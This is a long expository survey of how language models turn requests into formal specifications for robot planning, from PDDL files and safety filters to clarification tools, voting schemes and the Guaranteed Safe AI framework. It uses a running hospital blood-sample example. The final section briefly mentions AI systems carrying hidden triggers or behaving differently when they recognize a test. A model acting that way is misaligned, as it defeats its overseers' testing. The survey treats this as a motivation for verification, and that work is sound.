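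The language models treated the statistics almost as facts. They wrote more probable connections into the problem file more often, but once written, a connection had the same status as one the robot had seen. PDDL partly forces this, because a basic problem file can only list a fact or leave it out, and cannot record that a connection exists 83% of the time.

Huang and colleagues calculated the experiment's statistics from the test problems, so all of them were accurate. The study acknowledges that any claim about inaccurate statistics is an extrapolation. In the hospital, an out-of-date floor plan could fill the problem file with links that no longer exist. The robot would discover that each one was gone by running into a wall, and would look for new links missing from the plan only if the old ones left it stuck.

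Caution did not always reduce failures. In the household tasks, the cautious version had more failed attempts than the bold one when the language models wrote PDDL. In the coin task, some cautious runs failed because the language model did not update the robot's own position in the file.

Huang and colleagues recommend the bold approach where good background knowledge is available and a failed action is easy to reverse, as with a wrong click on a familiar website. They recommend caution where failures are serious or permanent, as in a laboratory procedure. The advice is sensible, but their experiments could not test it because a failed action in their simulators changed nothing. Huang and colleagues also gave the agents the goal at the start. The agents could use observations to correct their map of the rooms, but the experiments did not examine whether anyone wanted the coin they were sent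 to find.

### Becoming cautious when predictions fail

A robot can also respond to a faulty model without repairing it. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, did this for robots whose model is a neural network. The network learns from recordings of the robot at work instead of being written by a language model, and people cannot read it as they can a PDDL file. It compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after each action. A safety filter uses these predictions to decide whether to allow an action or replace it with a safer one.

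If the network's predictions are wrong, the filter may approve a dangerous action. Cao and Bansal therefore measure the distance between each prediction and what the cameras then show. The filter uses the recent distances to calculate a radius around its next prediction. It searches within that radius for the most dangerous state and judges the action by it. If predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

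The radius depends on a target for how often the real state may fall outside it, which was 20% in the experiments. The filter keeps a running value α, starting at the target, and updates it after every step:

α_next = α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the real state fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α by 0.04, which enlarges the next radius, and a hit raises α by 0.01, so four hits offset one miss. An upper limit on the radius keeps the filter from accounting for implausible states.

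In one simulation, a car reached a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The new filter detected the prediction errors and steered the car away from an obstacle. Two earlier filters, which didn't compare the predictions with anything outside the system, let it crash. One measured reliability by whether several predictors agreed, and they agreed because they had all learned from recordings without a slippery patch. The other checked whether the system's own safety estimates were consistent.

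Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. The results were more mixed in a simulated task with altered timing, where the filter based on agreement between predictors had the fewest failures but often brought the arm to a standstill.

The method has a theorem that bounds prediction errors but not accidents. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the real state falls outside the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble those used for calibration, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety and can react only after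 an error has appeared.

The filter also does not revise what counts as a failure. It learned that from recordings that people had labelled safe or unsafe, for example by whether the tomato landed outside the bin. A hospital could train a similar filter on journeys labelled as failures whenever the sample got warm. If the ice melted faster than predicted, the robot might turn back in time to save Ann's sample. On Ben's errand, the same filter would also act to keep the sample cold.

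## 2023 to 2026: asking people what they meant

Ben could have told the robot that his test needs an unchilled sample if the software had asked him. Several groups have built systems that check with the person who made the request. Some show how the language model interpreted the request, and others ask what the person meant.

### Which words became which part of the formula

Most people cannot read a formula in temporal logic, but they may be able to judge how a program interpreted one phrase in their own sentence. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea. A language model translates an English sentence into linear temporal logic (LTL) and lists which fragment of the sentence became which part of the formula. The user can change, delete or add entries, and the model then writes a new formula that takes the corrected list into account. The tool also queries the model several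 times, shows the most common translation of each fragment, and offers the others in a menu.

Suppose the nurse says "keep it cold until it reaches ward B". In LTL, "*p* until *q*" holds on a run if *q* is true at some moment and *p* is true at every moment before it. A first translation might be:

`in-cool-box s1` until `robot-at ward-b`

| Words | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| "keep it cold" | `in-cool-box s1` |
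| "until" | until |
| "it reaches ward B" | `robot-at ward-b` |

The first entry is wrong because the sample starts outside the box, on the laboratory bench. This makes the formula false in the starting state, so a planner would report that no plan exists. The nurse wants the sample in the box only once the robot has picked it up.

The last entry is wrong too, because it refers to the robot instead of the sample. This mistake causes no trouble on the usual errand. But if the robot happened to start at ward B, the formula would be satisfied from the first moment, and the robot could then fetch the sample on the open tray. With both entries corrected, the formula becomes:

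(`carried s1` → `in-cool-box s1`) until `at s1 ward-b`

The four-step plan satisfies it, and a plan that begins with `load-tray` breaks it. The list's main advantage is that a nurse who doesn't know formal logic might still notice the word "robot" next to "it reaches ward B".

To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a language model to find difficult, along with the formulas they had in mind. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translated 16 correctly on its own (44.4%). After up to three rounds of corrections, 31 were right (86.1%). Dantas and colleagues cite these two percentages as the ends of their range for temporal logic, so the top of that range includes human help. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and knew which formulas the experts wanted, whereas a nurse using the tool would not have the correct formulas to check against.

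One of the sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Codex took this to mean that *b* holds exactly two steps later, but the expert had meant that *b* holds either immediately or one step later. Many readers would probably choose a third meaning, that *b* holds at both of the next two steps, so only the expert could say which meaning was intended.

Some ambiguities make no difference, though. Cosler and colleagues' main example is "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which has two possible bracketings:

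- (*a* until *b*) or always *a*
- *a* until (*b* or always *a*)

Both formulas are true on exactly the same runs, so there is no need to ask the user which one is right.

### Questions about gaps and double meanings

With nl2spec, the user has to spot the faulty entry. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, describe a system that looks for problems in the request and asks about them. It writes formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds clock times and measured quantities to temporal logic. For example, this formula requires the sample to stay below 8 degrees for 20 minutes:

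always[0, 20] (temperature < 8)

The system distinguishes vague requests from ambiguous ones. A vague request lacks a time, a number or a logical link that the formula needs, as in "keep it cool for a while". An ambiguous request has more than one plausible reading. The system works in five steps:

1. A small language model, trained on vague and complete requirements, looks for missing information.
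2. If something is missing, GPT-4o asks the user about it and adds the answer to the request. The first two steps repeat until the request is complete.
3. A second detector, trained on ambiguous and clear sentences, judges whether the request has several readings.
4. If it does, GPT-4o translates the request into several formulas, turns each one back into English, and compares the descriptions. It then asks the user about the point on which they differ. Steps 3 and 4 also repeat.
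5. A language model writes the final formula.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with two signals, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If *x*₁ exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds, *x*₂ should decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how large the decrease should be, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2. Both questions are sensible. The final formula is:

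eventually[10, 150] (*x*₁ > 0.2) → always[0, 30] (*x*₂ < 0.5)

This formula does not reflect the user's second answer, which was lost in the last translation. Its 30 seconds start at time 0, so if *x*₁ crosses 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts *x*₂ during a period that ended 70 seconds earlier. It also requires *x*₂ to be below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5.

The main experiment used 2,000 requirements from two collections, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. In the table, "symbols" is the percentage of symbols that match the reference formula position by position, so an equivalent formula written differently scores lower. "Behaviour" is the percentage of sample signals on which the two formulas are both true or both false.

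| Method | DeepSTL: symbols / behaviour | STL-DivEn: symbols / behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| KGST, the best earlier system | 52.8 / 70.3 | 57.2 / 73.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no questions | 40.1 / 58.4 | 55.4 / 71.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with its own questions | 45.7 / 63.2 | 54.7 / 69.5 |
| ClarifySTL | 67.1 / 82.7 | 70.7 / 84.9 |

ClarifySTL scored 11 to 12 percentage points higher than KGST on behaviour. But when Claude asked its own questions, its scores rose only on DeepSTL and fell slightly on STL-DivEn. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern with four other general-purpose language models, so asking questions helps only if the questions are good.

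It is less clear how much ClarifySTL would help a nurse. The ten people who answered its questions all had at least three years' experience with STL. The requirements came from collections generated largely by programs and language models, so the participants weren't describing anything they wanted themselves. On DeepSTL, each requirement took 3.7 rounds on average, which is a lot for a routine errand.

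Still, the detectors could find problems that people miss. The ambiguity detector classified 93% of test sentences correctly, compared with 72% for three computer science students with some training and 55% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o rewrote clear sentences to create the ambiguous ones used to train and test the detector, so the detector may do worse on requests from real people.

### Rules that the user can approve

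Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, wanted people without training in logic to take part in verification. The user describes a task in English, and GPT-4 drafts a plan. GPT-4 also extracts the rules the plan must follow, translates them into LTL and then into code for a model checker, and describes each one in English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for new versions of the others.

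A slider sets how strict each rule is. At 100%, the system rejects any plan that breaks the rule. At a lower setting, the model checker is less likely to test the rule, and a violation produces only a warning. GPT-4 receives a list of the broken rules and revises the plan, with up to three attempts in total.

For Ben's errand, the list might include "whenever the robot carries the sample, the sample is in the cool box". If Ben left that rule unticked, the model checker would not apply it.

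Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people aged 19 to 48. Each participant worked on two of three tasks: scheduling a week, cooking for a dinner party, and escorting members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room without leaving certain pairs alone. They tried the full system and three versions with features removed. In questionnaires, they rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for usefulness, satisfaction and perceived plan quality, but not for ease of use.

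These results measure opinions about the system. Lee and colleagues did not report how many wrong rules participants approved. Participants described the model checker as a "safety net", but people could feel just as safe with a system that checked the wrong rules.

The participants did notice some errors. When Lee and colleagues removed the feature for correcting rules, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their requests. But interviews can't reveal a wrong rule that a participant ticked without noticing the mistake.

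### Turning a formula back into English

VeriPlan's users approve an English description of each formula, a technique called back-translation. The technique is useful only if the description matches the formula, and the same language model usually writes both.

Suppose GPT-4 writes the faulty formula that ends the cooling requirement when the *robot* is at ward B, and describes it as "the sample stays cold until it reaches ward B". The description matches the nurse's request but not the formula, so she recognizes her own words and approves the rule. This risk seems greatest when her request is still in the model's prompt while it writes the description.

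VeriPlan's own table of example rules contains a mismatch of this kind. One rule is that a robot should keep cleaning until it has finished or its battery is dead. The formula printed beside it has this form:

always (cleaning until (finished or not battery-dead))

While the battery works, "not battery-dead" is true, which satisfies the "until" immediately, so the formula requires the robot to clean only when the battery is dead. Anyone who read only the English sentence would approve it.

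Fang and colleagues had two people with STL experience compare formulas with GPT-4o's English descriptions of them. The two judged that GPT-4o had preserved the meaning in 95.2% of cases. GPT-4o had to follow a fixed scheme for variables and symbols, which limited how much its descriptions could vary. The 95.2% figure covers formulas in general, but wrong formulas matter most for approval, because a description that makes one sound right can hide the error.

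An ordinary program could back-translate the formula by replacing each operator with a fixed phrase. The faulty formula would then read "at every moment before the robot is at ward B, if the robot carries s1, then s1 is in the cool box". This description is faithful, but the nurse would have to work out what it permits.

### How well people judge specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a formal specification guarantees the intended result. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a signal temporal logic (STL) specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They earned extra money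 for correct answers.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about those that allowed a losing plan. A specification that leaves out the cool-box constraint has the same kind of flaw.

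The participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. A literal English description may therefore be little easier to judge than the formula, while a fluent description from a language model may not match the formula.

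The game was harder than some real approvals because participants had to work out the consequences of unfamiliar rules, whereas a nurse reading a rule about her own errand already knows what she wants. None of these studies measured how often people approve a wrong description of their own request, which a hospital would need to know.

Other experiments had mixed results, according to Siu and colleagues' summary. In a test by Andreas Bollin's group, students reading specifications in Z notation interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Ben Greenman's group found that even researchers who knew LTL had misconceptions about "until" and "eventually". Participants tended to be better at translating formulas into English than at writing formulas from English, which somewhat supports asking users to review specifications instead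 of writing them.

Rick Vinter's group found that computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real things. Readers may do the same with a name such as `in-cool-box` and assume that the box is cold even if no rule requires ice.

Siu and colleagues also looked for evidence for the common claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

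### Robots that ask only when unsure

A robot that asks about every errand saves the nurse little work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that has the robot ask only when its language model is uncertain and gives a statistical guarantee on task completion.

The language model suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software then asks the model which option is right and records the probability the model gives each letter. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

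The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. First, people label the right option in *N* example scenarios. Each scenario receives a score of 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right option, so a high score means a poor prediction. If *ε* is the failure rate that the user will accept, *q* is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

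For a new request, the robot keeps all options with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. This guarantees that

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*

With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15%, *q* is the 341st smallest score. The guarantee holds because the score of a new scenario from the same source as the examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2. The nurse says "take it to the ward", and the language model gives ward B a probability of 0.55 and ward D 0.35. The robot keeps both and asks which one she means. If ward B had 0.9, the robot would go there without asking.

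The probability in this guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. A hospital would want to calibrate its robot only once, so Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, in which there is at least a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set with which the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of new tasks. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest probability that the language model gave to a right option at any step.

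The guarantee doesn't require the language model's probabilities to be accurate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, but KnowNo still reached its target by asking for help more often.

The method assumes that the calibration scenarios and the new ones are independent samples from the same distribution. This may no longer be true if the hospital opens a new ward or introduces a new blood test. Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer faithfully, that the language model receives a text description of all the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

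The last assumption failed noticeably in a test with a robot in an office kitchen. The target success rate was 85%. With KnowNo, the robot chose an acceptable step in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it chose an acceptable step in 62% of trials and completed 51% of the tasks.

The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If one request in 20 is like Ben's, the robot could wrongly chill every such sample without asking and still be right 95% of the time. To protect patients like Ben's, a hospital would have to calibrate the robot separately for unusual tests.

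### Requirements that nobody has thought of

People can correct a wrong rule or answer a question only if they know what they want. The list in nl2spec starts from phrases in the request, so it can easily omit a requirement that the nurse never mentioned. ClarifySTL asks about missing times, numbers and logical links, and Fang and colleagues instruct it not to bring up anything else. This keeps the language model from adding requirements of its own, but the system also won't ask whether the sample can be shaken. A robot with KnowNo won't ask either if the language model is confident about the next step.

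A finished plan can help people notice what they left out. Five of VeriPlan's participants said its feedback revealed solutions they had not considered, such as bringing a family member back to the waiting room. One of them also sorted the proposed weekly schedules and put those with meetings straight after a workout in a less favoured group, because they disliked arriving sweaty. Few people would think to mention this before seeing a timetable.

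The plan for the blood sample contains only places, containers and movements. If the corridor floor is rough enough to damage the sample, the plan won't show it, and the nurse may not know that roughness matters. She could approve every rule and answer every question correctly, and the laboratory might still need another sample.

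## 2023 to 2026: comparing independent formalizations and testing specifications

Asking the nurse takes up her time, and she may approve a wrong rule without noticing, so some researchers have looked for specification errors without involving her. Several systems formalize the same request more than once and compare the results. If the results differ, one formalization is wrong or the request has several readings. Formalizations that agree may still share a mistake.

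### Voting on formulas

In 2025, Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, presented a planner for drones and robot arms that chooses its specification by vote:

1. A language model explains the user's command and rewords it, 20 times over.
2. For each rewording, a language model trained for the task writes ten LTL formulas.
3. A program called Spot checks which of these 200 formulas are logically equivalent and groups them.
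4. The planner adopts a formula from the largest group.

The third step lets formulas that look different but permit the same runs count as votes for one reading.

Voting raised the share of correct formulas from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for commands to a robot arm. The planner then blocks any step that would make the winning formula impossible to satisfy, even if that formula is wrong.

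The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Suppose a language model translates a request correctly 70% of the time, its samples are independent, and there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. With five samples, the right answer wins if it comes up at least three times:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Five votes therefore raise the chance of a correct formula from 70% to about 84%, and more votes bring it closer to 100%. Wu and colleagues argue that any accuracy above 50% is enough for voting to give high confidence.

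But the 70% has to be the model's accuracy on the particular request. Suppose the language model always reads seven requests out of ten correctly and always misreads the other three. Its average accuracy is 70%, and voting doesn't change that, however many samples there are. Voting can even lower accuracy. If the wording of a request leads to the right reading only 30% of the time, a majority of five samples will be correct only about 16% of the time. In "keep it cold until it reaches ward B", for instance, most samples might take the second "it" to mean the robot, and the misreading would win the vote.

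SELP's results suggest that a misreading is sometimes more common than the correct reading among the 200 formulas generated for a command. If each formula had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, the correct group would almost certainly be the largest every time. Yet voting chose a wrong formula for 2% of the drone commands and 4.8% of the robot-arm commands. The rewordings are meant to prevent this by varying the text, but a language model generates them all from the same sentence.

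The commands were also unusually complete, because a program generated the formulas first and translated them into English, which GPT-4 then reworded. A nurse's request may omit a requirement, and interpreting the request 200 times won't supply it.

### A separate specification for a farm robot

Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish*, tried to give the plans and specifications of farm robots the independent origins that De Millo and colleagues considered essential. One copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission plan, and another writes an LTL formula that the plan should satisfy. Both read the user's request and the same background files, such as a map of the field and a list of the robot's actions, but neither sees the other's work. The system then makes three checks:

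1. It compares the number of tasks into which the two copies have divided the mission.
2. Spot generates example runs that satisfy the formula. An arbiter, which can be a person but was GPT-5 in the experiments, judges whether these runs match the request. If they don't, Claude rewrites the formula.
3. The model checker SPIN tests whether the plan satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, Claude rewrites the plan.

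The copies share only the number of tasks because Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that even trivial further information biased them.

The formulas cannot use "always", so that a finite run can satisfy them. The nurse's rule can still be written as "(if carried, then in the cool box) until the sample is at ward B".

One request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean one reading at each tree, two at each, or two readings taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the example runs from Claude's first formula, and Claude then changed its interpretation. But GPT-5 had only the request and the background files, so it could judge which interpretation was more plausible but not which one the user meant.

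Across 14 missions with five attempts each, 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The system detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten of them. One mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when the request was explicit, but in only two when the researchers reworded it in vaguer, qualitative terms.

Four of the missions came from farmers, and all 20 attempts at these succeeded without conflict. But one farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. Claude had the dimensions in its background files and still planned a row that would take the robot out of the field. A request to plant 300 feet of beans is among the four missions with a perfect score, so the formula and the arbiter apparently did not catch the error either. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

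The two copies of Claude work separately, but they have the same training and read the same text, so they are likely to share many misreadings. For Ben's blood sample, both might assume that blood has to stay cold. One would write a plan that uses the cool box, the other would write a formula that requires it, and SPIN would find no conflict. GPT-5 comes from a different company, so it should share fewer of these misreadings, though researchers have found correlated errors between different language models too.

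### One text in two languages

Wrong answers would agree less often if the language model had to approach the same text in different ways. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* by having the model write the specification in two artificial languages with different building blocks. Their specifications were for programs, not plans.

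Take the rule "if the sample is carried, then it is in the cool box". One language might have these two building blocks:

- "if the sample is carried, then …"
- "the sample is in the cool box"

The other might have three:

- "if …, then …"
- "the sample is carried"
- "the sample is in the cool box"

Both languages can express the rule, but it has two parts in the first and three in the second. A language model therefore can't translate one version into the other word for word, and has to work out the structure again.

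For each task, the language model first writes ten ordinary formulas, some of which may be wrong. A program cuts them into fragments in two ways and uses each set of fragments as the building blocks of a language. It ensures that both languages can express all ten formulas, but that no formula has the same structure in both. The language model then writes ten specifications in each language, and a solver looks for equivalent pairs. The system accepts a specification only if it has an equivalent in the other language.

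Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that receives a list of numbers and must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 sampled specifications, only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so a vote chose the wrong specification. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is position 1 (counting from 0), but a faulty program that stops searching too early returns −1, and the wrong specification would accept it. The two-language method accepted the correct specification.

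They tested the method on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. In the table, "covered" is the share of tasks for which a method accepted at least one specification, and "correct" is the average share of accepted specifications that passed all the tests. The figures are averages over three settings of two fairly small language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash.

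| Method | HumanEval+: covered / correct | LiveCodeBench: covered / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among 30 formulas | 73.3% / 33.1% | 48.8% / 20.2% |
| Translating into English and back, then comparing | 64.6% / 37.5% | 52.0% / 18.5% |
| Two languages | 29.8% / 50.8% | 8.8% / 46.6% |

About half the specifications that the two-language method accepted were still wrong. In most of these cases, none of the ten original formulas was right, so both languages consisted of pieces of wrong formulas.

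The method also made shared mistakes only somewhat rarer. When two specifications in ordinary notation were both wrong, they had the same meaning in 25.2% of cases on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each new language, these figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Part of the improvement in the table may therefore come from the method accepting mainly the easier tasks. But the different structures also seem to contribute, because the average share of correct specifications fell by about a third when the researchers built each language from a random half of the formulas and dropped the structural requirement.

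Low coverage would be tolerable in a hospital if the system asked the nurse whenever it accepted nothing. The disagreement might suggest what to ask. One exercise was to decide whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the instructions didn't say what happens if the second word is empty. Most of the ordinary formulas required the answer "true" in that case, and only two required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of the ten specifications required "false", while all ten in the other required "true". The comparison exposed a gap in the instructions that voting would have hidden.

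People can compare sources that are more independent than two outputs of one language model. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes how his group and engineers at Google wrote a formal model of part of SPIR-V, a language for programs that run on graphics chips. They compared the model with the written standard, several test suites, an existing checking program and the judgment of experts. Every disagreement revealed a mistake in at least one of these, and the official standard now includes the group's reformulated rules. A hospital could similarly compare the language model's problem file with the laboratory's own list of which tests need chilled samples. That list could expose the mistake on Ben's errand, because the laboratory didn't base it on his message.

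### Right answers, wrong answers and mutants

Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. A test needs only one formalization and an example whose correct outcome is known. The specification should accept a correct output (a positive case) and reject an incorrect one (a negative case).

Positive cases alone cannot reveal a specification that permits too much. Consider an exercise in which a program has to sort every third number in a list and leave the others where they are. A specification needs three conditions:

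- The output contains the same numbers as the input.
- The numbers in the other positions haven't moved.
- Every third number, starting with the first, is in order.

If the author forgets the first condition, the specification still accepts every right answer, but it also accepts wrong ones, such as 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0 for the list 2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10. A negative test case with this output would expose the omission.

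Mutants are a convenient source of negative cases. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with a small deliberate fault, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". If its output differs from the correct program's, that output is wrong and a good specification should reject it. Dai and colleagues used 779 mutants for HumanEval+ and 2,587 for LiveCodeBench, 1,618 of which were real wrong answers people had submitted.

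Some specifications can't be run directly on test cases because they contain conditions such as "for every number", which a computer could never finish checking one number at a time. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each specification two postconditions, or statements of what a correct output looks like. One is a general logical statement, and the other is a small program that returns true or false. A formal proof in Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, shows that the two agree for every valid input. Lean can then run test cases on the small program, and the results also apply to the logical statement.

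The proof cannot show that either version matches the exercise. An expert reviewed 300 problems that had passed the tests and the checks by language-model judges. In nine, both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding. The review and later proofs also found other kinds of error, bringing the total number of faulty problems to 22.

### How well language models write program specifications

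Wang and colleagues also used the test results as a reward for training Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The table compares it with other models by the percentage of specifications accepted on the first attempt, both on the researchers' own 300 problems and on Verina, an independent collection of 189.

| Language model | Wang and colleagues' problems | Verina, no test cases in the prompt | Verina, test cases in the prompt |
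|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 4.5 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 42.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 65.7 | 84.5 | 91.9 |

These scores are probably a little too high. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that the tests and judges had accepted and found that ten were wrong, all because of errors in the definition of a valid input.

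GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Verina doubled when its prompt included test cases. Some of the gain may come from seeing the expected format, but test cases also show what the author of an exercise wants where the text is unclear. They can therefore help a language model write a specification as well as expose mistakes in it.

In August 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues reported much lower scores in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They tested six language models on 164 exercises from HumanEval, the set on which HumanEval+ is based. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% of its specifications accepted, followed by GPT-5 with 15.24% and Claude 4.5 Opus with 14.63%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, which explains some of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results.

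The method of testing probably explains more of it. Each exercise had about 756 positive cases, and Gemini had to prove formally that the specification accepted each one, rather than simply run the cases. When experts' specifications were tested the same way, Gemini completed all the proofs for only 30.49% of them. Most of those failures presumably came from Gemini's difficulty with the proofs, so the 28.05% is weak evidence of how many of its own specifications were wrong.

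Each exercise also had ten negative cases from mutants, but these eliminated no specification that had passed the positive ones. Yang and colleagues think that the many positive cases had already filtered out the bad specifications, and that short programs leave little room for permissive ones. Gemini first judged whether a specification accepted the wrong output and tried to prove that it did only if the answer was yes, so a permissive specification could also pass if Gemini misjudged it.

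### Test runs for the hospital robot

For a delivery, a test case is a complete run labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used labelled plans to repair the model of what actions do, but here the labels test the specification and the model stays as it is. Three runs are enough to separate several versions of Ann's requirement:

- Run 1: the robot takes the sample from the laboratory to ward B in the cool box. The specification should accept this.
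- Run 2: the robot makes the same journey with the sample on the open tray. The specification should reject this.
- Run 3: the robot starts at ward B, fetches the sample and brings it back on the open tray. The specification should reject this too.

Each specification in the table also includes the goal that the sample ends up at ward B:

| Constraint in the specification | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
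|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) |
| `in-cool-box s1` until `robot-at ward-b` | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) |
| (`carried s1` → `in-cool-box s1`) until `robot-at ward-b` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) |
| always (`carried s1` → `in-cool-box s1`) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Run 2 exposes the missing cool-box constraint, which VAL, the monitor and the tests for vacuous or contradictory specifications did not detect. Only Run 3 exposes the error in the third row, a confusion between the robot and the sample.

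Most of the evidence for such tests comes from code, since SELP and the farm robot are the only planning systems among these studies. Testing should be easier for plans in some ways. A program can check a finite run against a temporal formula step by step, so the formula doesn't need a second, executable version with a proof. Comparing formulas may also be easier, because Spot can in principle always decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, while the solver in Dai and colleagues' experiments sometimes ran out of time.

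The labels are a bigger obstacle. A programming exercise comes with a correct solution that a computer can run to check a mutant's output, but a new hospital errand does not, and the right label depends on whose errand it is. Run 2 is a negative case for Ann, while Ben would label it acceptable because his sample must not be chilled. The label therefore contains the information about intent that was missing from VAL's inputs.

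Somebody has to think of Run 2 before labelling it, and an engineer who realizes that the tray is a problem would probably have already written the constraint. Tests are still useful for catching the language model's slips, because the hospital can write them once and run them on the specification for every similar errand. They are less useful for catching the omission of a requirement that nobody has considered.

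Mutation might help with this. A program could change one step of the four-step plan at a time, for example by replacing `load-cool-box` with `load-tray`, without anyone having thought about temperature. The nurse would say which of the altered deliveries she would accept. She would reject the tray but might accept a route that uses the lift, so the program could not assume that every change makes the plan worse. None of these studies tried this with plans, and it would bring back the questions that the automatic methods were supposed to avoid. The program could also make only changes that can be expressed in the model. The hospital model has no clock, so the program could not generate a delayed delivery for the nurse to judge.

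## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems whose mistakes could do far more damage than a few warm blood samples, such as systems that manage a power grid or search for new medicines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework with the same parts as the blood-sample errand: a model, a specification and a checker. David Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funded a similar research programme called Safeguarded AI. His 16 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their critics mostly accept that proofs work, but doubt that anyone can supply a good enough model and specification.

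### What the guarantee covers

In this framework, the world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about risk. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it fails. Either result holds only relative to the world model.

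Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Someone may have planted a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, or the system may recognize a test and behave differently during it. Relying on test results also means assuming that the future will resemble the test. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

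The paper rates each of the three parts on its own scale. The scale for verifiers runs from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 includes a proof that the probability of failure is zero relative to the model. VAL provides roughly this guarantee for a finished plan, whether or not the specification includes the cool-box constraint.

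The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 2 is an English text that an opaque AI system interprets, and level 3 is a set of hand-written rules for limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context.

### Allowing for a wrong model

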